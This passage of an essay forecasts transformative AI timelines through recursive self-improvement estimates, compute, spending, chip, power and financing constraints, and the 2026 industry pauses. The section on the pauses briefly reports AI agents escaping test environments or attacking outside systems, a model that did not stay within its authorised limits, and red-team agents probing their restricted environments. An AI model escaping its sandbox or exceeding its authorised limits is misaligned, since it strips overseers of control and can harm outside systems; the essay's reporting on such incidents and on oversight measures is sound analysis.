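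Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to sustain itself without new chips or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. By then, ideas have become harder to find, so keeping up the same pace of improvement takes about three times the research effort. If each point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive, 7 points roughly triple the effective research effort, which is just enough to sustain the pace. If the gain per point is larger, progress accelerates.

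They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% per point since the launch of AI coding agents. At that rate, seven points don't quite double research productivity, and progress slows down without further outside help. They think the figure has been rising, so this could change. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

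Weak feedback speeds up progress but doesn't end the dependence on compute. The strength of the loop is the ratio of the estimated figure to the required one, 9/15 or 0.6. In a model like this, a loop of that strength multiplies the effect of adding chips or staff from outside by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If chips and staff grow half as fast, progress is still half as fast, because the multiplier hasn't changed. The proportional rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived therefore still holds with a good deal of help from AI, once growth is steady and as long as the loop's strength stays constant and below one. It fails if the loop keeps getting stronger, because the multiplier then rises while compute growth falls.

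*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the feedback into two parts. AI systems have to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only humans can do will limit the pace of research. They also have to get more work out of each chip, or a fixed number of chips will have to cover more tasks and the amount of automated labour will never grow. A software-only acceleration requires both kinds of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

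Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. On the baseline assumptions about how long research tasks are, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of past horizon growth to better algorithms and the rest to compute. The improvement in capability is 3.45 times what a self-sustaining acceleration requires, but the improvement in efficiency is only 1.07 times the requirement. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both improvements were large enough in 49% of the draws. The ranges for the inputs reflect only how much published estimates disagree, so Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability that the acceleration will happen.

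Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run automated researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' compute model includes the experiments but not the researchers, so it is not surprising that the two models lead to different conclusions.

How much this gap matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, a company that gets more research labour can make do with less compute. But researchers may need to test ideas at the scale of the largest current models, and those experiments keep getting bigger. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, labour and compute hardly substituted for each other, so a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The data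 don't settle which version is right. One reason to take the compute limit seriously is that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its products.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project gives more weight to feedback from AI research than Whitfill and colleagues do. Its August 2026 update starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1, which they expect to grow exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or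 21 months.

This simple version leaves out compute, so it has the same weakness as a METR chart that plots progress against dates. The full model includes compute and lets automated research change the pace of progress. The August update also accounted for the time companies need to train new models before they can benefit from new algorithms, which somewhat slowed the predicted acceleration after the automated coder. Even forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research soon think a shortage of chips would slow it.

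Kokotajlo based his doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He chose a longer doubling time than those answers imply, mainly because colleagues whose judgment he respects believed the pace was slower.

### How much AI speeds up research so far

METR has repeatedly found reasons to distrust such surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were asked. In METR's own survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, while respondents reported a threefold gain in speed. People who finish a task three times as fast don't necessarily produce three times as much value,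 since they may spend the extra time on things that were not worth doing before.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' productivity without relying on self-reports. He used Anthropic's announcement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That assumption is very uncertain, and others at METR disagree with him.

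METR's visit to Anthropic produced better evidence. Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

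Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

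The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that METR published in July. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models were tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. People had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% of speed cost $2,500. Each AI model had a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated that AI was cheaper than human researchers only for projects below a certain cost, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

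The models in the speedrun had to start from a record that volunteers had been improving for nearly two years, which made new improvements hard to find, and Anthropic's researchers now use stronger models. The experiment also tested AI working alone, whereas the speed-up at Anthropic comes mostly from people and AI working together. So both results can be true. But a software-only acceleration eventually needs AI that can work without people, and the speedrun is more informative about that than a survey.

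### Progress per unit of compute

I think METR's study shows, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic now gets more progress from the same growth in compute. If the multiplier in the compute model has doubled, halving the growth of compute today would return progress to its early 2025 pace. Anyone who applied the old ratio would expect half that pace, and therefore far too long a delay.

Anthropic may still need growing compute. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute kept growing throughout, and nobody has observed what AI-assisted research achieves when that growth stops. Imas and Garicano's finding about spending supports the same conclusion.

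Automated research itself uses a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. A company that relies mostly on AI researchers needs chips to run them, so a chip shortage would also leave it short of researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise expects the trend to lead to AI that designs its own successors only "given enough compute".

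According to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months in training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms. METR isn't confident in this assessment. For compute, it presumably assumes that Anthropic will receive the chips it expects to have by then.

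## The money, chips and electricity that near-term forecasts need

Anthropic can use the chips it expects next year only if manufacturers deliver them, lenders finance them and utilities power them. Anyone who extends the compute trend to 2030 assumes that all three will keep doing this for several companies at once, in amounts that multiply every year.

### How fast spending has to grow

Suppose a company's compute has to grow by a factor of *g* each year, and a dollar buys *p* times as much computation as it did a year earlier. Then spending has to grow each year by a factor of

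g / p.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts *p* at 1.49 for AI chips. The value of *g* depends on whose compute the forecaster means.

| Compute that keeps its trend | Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Growth in spending over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | 5× | 3.4× | 127× |
| OpenAI's total compute, at its 2024–25 pace | 4× | 2.7× | 52× |
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.7× | 8× |

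The middle row matters most for the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, which counts experiments as well as training. So far companies have been able to fund this growth. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.7-fold growth in the table. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If that rate grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $2.1 trillion in 2030, close to 2% of current world output.

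OpenAI plans to spend much less than that. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February and raised it to $856 billion in July. Its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030, as the cash projections in the July presentation do, spending has to grow by about 65% a year to reach that total. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.49 gives compute growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with fourfold in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's plan therefore already includes slower compute growth, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about six months under Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

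These results are sensitive to *p*. Epoch AI's 90% interval for it is 1.36 to 1.66, which means spending on the largest training runs would have to multiply by between 82 and 183 in four years. Performance per dollar has also grown unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate is also based on the purchase price of chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent finished data centres, so it only approximates the growth in what a dollar buys them.

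### Taking a larger share

The two leading AI companies have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world's chip supply has grown because others were using most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably still brings the share to less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and many other workloads.

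Suppose the top two together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

To keep quadrupling compute from that point, the whole industry would have to raise its spending 2.7-fold every year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch suggests for 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of world output. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically, and concludes that compute scaling "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

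*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. By its estimate, repeating this decade's growth in compute for pretraining (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) would otherwise take until about 2050.

In both arguments, the compute trend can continue past 2029 if AI earns enough to pay for it. Forecasting TAI in 2032 by extending that trend is therefore circular, because the trend reaches 2032 only if AI is already transforming the economy a few years earlier. A forecast of TAI in 2028 avoids the problem, since the companies can grow until then by taking a larger share.

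### What has changed since 2024

Two years ago the doubts were mostly about engineering. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could technically keep growing about fourfold a year. It considered electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's public figures. At fivefold growth a year, reaching it would take 3.7 years.

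The four limits did not include whether anyone would pay for such a run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later added investment to the analysis and still forecast that the trends would continue. But it listed investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend, along with shortages of chips or energy and the automation of research.

Since then companies have spent the money, and have now reached the limits of what their other businesses can pay for.

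### Who is paying

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The technology commentator Charles Fitzgerald tracks their capital spending. By his count in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the same period. Alphabet alone has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services in future years.

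Shareholders have started to object to AI spending. Chittum (2026) writes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, the worst trading day in its history. AI spending was only part of the reason, because Google's search business had also slowed. *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, Finance.ua's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, puts the loss in market value across the large technology companies at nearly $900 billion.

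Even so, the companies are not cutting back. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion together. Bank of America's estimate, which may count more companies, goes up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). For chip supply to keep growing 2.5-fold, spending has to rise by 68%, which would take the four from about $730 billion to $1.23 trillion, more than either estimate. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its own spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, which could make up some of the difference. With SpaceX included, the total is high enough using Bank of America's estimate but slightly too low using Fitzgerald's.

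The big companies will keep building only if AI developers can pay to rent what they build. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 figure roughly 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) adds that OpenAI is still trying to complete a funding round that it had already scaled back to $20 billion.

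OpenAI is in no immediate danger, because it held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). But its plans assume that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. Revenue would have to grow by about 30% every quarter, starting from the $13 billion OpenAI expects this quarter. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027. At that rate, $100 billion would last about 16 months.

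Anthropic looks healthier. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, with an operating loss of only $567 million, and it raised more than $100 billion in its initial public offering in November. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives its computing commitments as $895 billion, about half of which falls due by the end of 2030. About $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and the remaining years to 2030 average about $116 billion. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but the existing ones fall far short of the trillions that the trend requires.

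### Will lenders carry on?

The strongest argument for continued investment comes from how Anthropic's computing has been financed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing plans that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Other companies took on most of this debt. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of the lenders' remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. A similar arrangement, backed by Google, raised $15.2 billion for five data centres.

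Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Part of the difference compensates them for being repaid last, so they seem to consider Anthropic a fairly ordinary risk. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

That seems right for 2027, but the guarantees offer less protection than they appear to. The guarantors, Google and Broadcom, earn part of their money from the same boom, so they would be short of cash in the same conditions that left Anthropic unable to pay its rent. Google's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the quarter after the debt deals. Meta also plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from chip makers, which would tie suppliers and customers together even more closely.

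Financing may fail first at the smaller companies that supply the large ones. Microsoft rents computing capacity from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and some of the capacity it expected in the third quarter arrived late. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), an article from Taiwan's United Daily News group, describes worries that rising interest rates will make borrowing too expensive for these companies and that lenders may withdraw. If they do, Microsoft will report a chip shortage that was caused by a lack of credit.

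The evidence on demand is mixed. The hourly rent for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and in October Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. By early December, The Information had reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. This may be the start of a glut, or it may be the normal fall in rents on old chips when better ones arrive.

### What a crash would do to compute

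Chips keep working after their owner's share price collapses. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of what existed at the end of that year was new. If spending on chips then stayed level while performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the chips added in the first year would provide about as much compute as the world already had, doubling the stock. Over four years the stock would grow about ninefold, compared with 81-fold if it kept tripling every year.

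If spending stays level, the stock of compute grows 9-fold in four years instead of 81-fold. Because 9 is the square root of 81, this halves the growth rate of compute and, on Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the pace of AI progress. If spending falls by half and stays there, the stock still grows fivefold in four years, at a little over a third of the original growth rate. These figures ignore old chips wearing out and assume, optimistically, that a shrunken industry would keep paying for research into better chips.

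In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their businesses brought in, while Microsoft brought in $19 billion more than it spent. Together, the four had a shortfall of about $27 billion, with capital spending of $207 billion. If lenders had refused to cover the shortfall, the companies could have closed it by cutting capital spending by about 13%. A credit crisis that did not affect the companies' ordinary businesses would therefore look much like the case of level spending. A recession that also reduced advertising and cloud sales would bring them closer to the case in which spending halves.

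OpenAI depends much more on investors and could fail outright. If it did, its rented data centres would still exist, and their owners would look for other tenants, perhaps at low rents. A surviving rival with cash could end up with more compute than it had planned. One company's bankruptcy would affect the date of the first TAI less than a fall in total spending would.

### Chips and the factories that make them

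Money helps only if manufacturers can turn it into chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, so at least one large supplier is still expanding quickly.

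Memory is also getting more expensive. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to push up its spending in the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. Some of the increase in capital budgets may therefore be covering higher prices for parts. Expensive memory reduces the computation that a dollar buys, and the 49% yearly gain comes from data that end in 2025. If the gain fell to 20% a year, spending would have to reach 19 times today's level after four years, instead of 8 times, to keep chip supply on its trend.

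Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design AI chips, but they depend on TSMC to manufacture almost all of the advanced ones. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, though most of its leading factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce world output by about 5% in its first year, and that a war would reduce it by about 10%. The effect on AI would be proportionally much larger.

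If a blockade stopped nearly all deliveries of new chips, data centres would keep running, and chips already shipped would take a few months to install. During those months, the leading developers could also outbid other users for existing machines. The top five had just under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking the rest would roughly double their own, equivalent to six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. After those few months of buying and installing, their compute would stop growing until the blockade ended or factories elsewhere replaced the lost production, and replacing it would take years.

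China could not quickly take TSMC's place. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, though one site is only a rough guide to a country's capacity.

Governments can also restrict chips without a conflict. American rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although those companies can still rent computing power remotely. The rules have had little effect on total world sales, according to Epoch's figures. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and sold $4.4 billion worth in the first quarter of 2025. After the United States tightened the rules that spring, H20 sales fell to $0.2 billion by the third quarter. Quarterly spending on all the AI chips that Epoch tracks still rose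 from $42 billion to $60 billion during 2025. Export controls change which country gets the chips, so they matter little to a forecast of the first TAI anywhere, though they matter a great deal to a forecast about China.

### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If this capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average combined output of all power stations in the United States. No single company will use that much electricity in 2030, and OpenAI doesn't expect to. It forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts, for example, would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

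The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected in 2025 that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double their 2024 use and equivalent to an average draw of about 108 gigawatts. OpenAI alone would pass that level in 2029 if its power use kept tripling. The projection is over a year old and predates the latest spending plans, but a revision of ordinary size would not close the gap between the two trends.

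Better chips will let compute grow faster than power use. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year while its power use tripled, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year. With power use growing 2.5-fold a year and the same gain in efficiency, compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

In April 2025, Epoch AI expected electricity to become a constraint before chips or money did. It projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The industry has since found more power than a pessimist might have expected. AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the capacity of AI data centres in the United States at 5 gigawatts.

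Developers have met the demand for electricity partly by dividing it among many sites. The five data centres financed for Anthropic have a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, and their developers already held the sites, permits and grid connections. A new site may wait years for a connection, and a utility, state regulator or local council can refuse it. Scattered sites work well for serving customers and for many experiments, but a very large training run is easier to do in one place.

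Large sites take about two years to build, so forecasters can already see most of those that will be running in 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit. Two more doublings by January 2028 would take the record to 6 million. The largest site that Epoch names for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million. A rival may have something bigger under construction, but on present evidence the record is falling about five months behind its trend.

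A shortage of electricity would usually slow AI progress without stopping it. If utilities could add only a fixed number of gigawatts a year, compute would still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year. Companies could also build in countries with spare power, but they would then depend on more governments.

### Signs that supply is failing

Most of these inputs leave public evidence well before they would affect benchmark scores. The thresholds below are rough estimates derived from the growth rates above.

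| Input | What would have to hold | Who supplies it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Growth of about 70% a year, rising towards 170% once the leading developers can't increase their share of compute | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX | The first four plan to spend well under $1.2 trillion in 2027 and SpaceX does not fill the gap |
| Developers' revenue | OpenAI's revenue triples in 2027, and Anthropic's grows fast enough to meet its commitments | Business customers and subscribers | OpenAI's revenue is well below $22 billion in the second quarter of 2027 |
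| Credit | Lenders keep paying for chips and buildings before any rent comes in | Bond investors and private credit funds, with guarantees from Google and Broadcom | Debt without a guarantee costs far more than 8.5%, or smaller cloud companies can't refinance |
| Computation per dollar | Gains of about 49% a year | Chip designers and memory makers | Memory prices rise faster than chips improve |
| Chip production | TSMC's factories in Taiwan keep running and can ship their products | TSMC, its suppliers, and peace in the Taiwan Strait | Sales of new compute grow much less than 2.5-fold a year after Rubin arrives, or ships stop calling at Taiwanese ports |
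| Electricity | Power for the leading developers grows about 2.5-fold a year | Utilities, grid operators, regulators and local councils | Hyperion and its rivals slip beyond early 2028, or finished buildings stand without power |

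## Deliberate slowdowns and the assumption that nobody intervenes

AI development can be delayed by a disaster, such as a blockade of Taiwan, or by a deliberate decision, such as a company halting training because its own monitors found something alarming. In the second case the monitoring has worked as intended, as it does when a building site stops work because an inspector has found cracks in the foundations.

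The possibility of a deliberate slowdown complicates the idea that fast timelines assume a well-functioning society. A country with competent regulators and honest companies is more likely to notice that AI is becoming dangerous and better able to intervene. If two forecasters agree about the technology, the one with more faith in government might reasonably give a later date. But such a country also supplies capital and engineers more reliably, so good institutions can move the date either way.

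Pressure to intervene also depends on how advanced AI is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought AI was dangerous enough to justify slowing down and advanced enough to make the extra time useful. If others reason as he does, support for a slowdown will grow as TAI gets closer, and the relatively low pressure to intervene in 2023 is a poor guide to how much there will be in 2029.

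### The pauses of 2026

The companies' pauses followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments or attacked outside systems. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not call for a slowdown yet. They pointed out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

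By 19 August, the industry seemed to be holding back, even though the companies had no formal agreement to do so. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
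| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

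OpenAI describes its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest but also very short. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control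 Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Anthropic's delay is longer but lets more of the work continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to improve the next generation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident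 prompted the delay.

It is unclear how firm these measures are. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards in January, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the testing and auditing Amodei wants might lack real enforcement. He also thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the employee-level access it promised outside evaluators.

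OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's announcement. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. By most definitions, TAI would arrive before such limits mattered, so they would hardly delay it. Their other principle, which could apply sooner, would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models.

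### What governments want

The American government's position is mixed. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, which committed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their general release. Such vetting would affect when customers get a model more than when the company that builds it has it.

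A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Neither step requires anyone to slow down, though a slowdown agreement would need something like them first. China called the American proposals for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

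*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would go much further than the accord. Regulators could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could be used to help improve its successors, and an agency could extend that period. A forecaster would then have to predict the agency's decisions as well as the companies'. Local councils can already slow AI somewhat by refusing permits for data centres, but only one site at a time.

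### How much time the pauses cost

A six-week delay in pretraining may delay TAI by less than six weeks. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

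Amodei is less dismissive. In notes summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he accepts that the smaller projects will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Both could be right if Amodei means the date of Anthropic's next model. That model might come out a month late but be better than it would have been in November, so later milestones would hardly move.

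The waiting period matters more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the longer wait applies even to small improvements. The estimates also depend on how much AI contributes to research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects arguments that it has contributed fairly little so far. If those arguments are right, withholding a new model from researchers would cause a shorter delay than Lifland expects, although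 the milestones would probably be further away.

Even a deliberately exaggerated estimate of the delay from the 2026 pauses is small. If a single leading company had taken all three pauses in a row (OpenAI's two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and Anthropic's six weeks) and made no progress during them, it would have lost 67 days. That is a little over half a doubling of the time horizon at four months per doubling. The middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts covered at least 23 years, and 67 days is less than 1% of that.

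The assumption that nobody intervenes has held so far, apart from delays of a few weeks at most. Forecasts made at the start of 2026 that ignored possible pauses have therefore lost almost no accuracy.

A slowdown as long as Amodei wants would affect forecasts more. He wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that his milestone would arrive by the end of 2028. If every scenario were delayed by two years, that would become a 27% chance by the end of 2030, the year of his original median. By Lifland's figures, however, the measures Anthropic has adopted would provide only a few weeks of delay, and the law Amodei proposes would provide a few months.

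### Slowdowns of several years

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* describes the group's proposal for a "verified slowdown", under which the United States, China and other powers would put off superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, says development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

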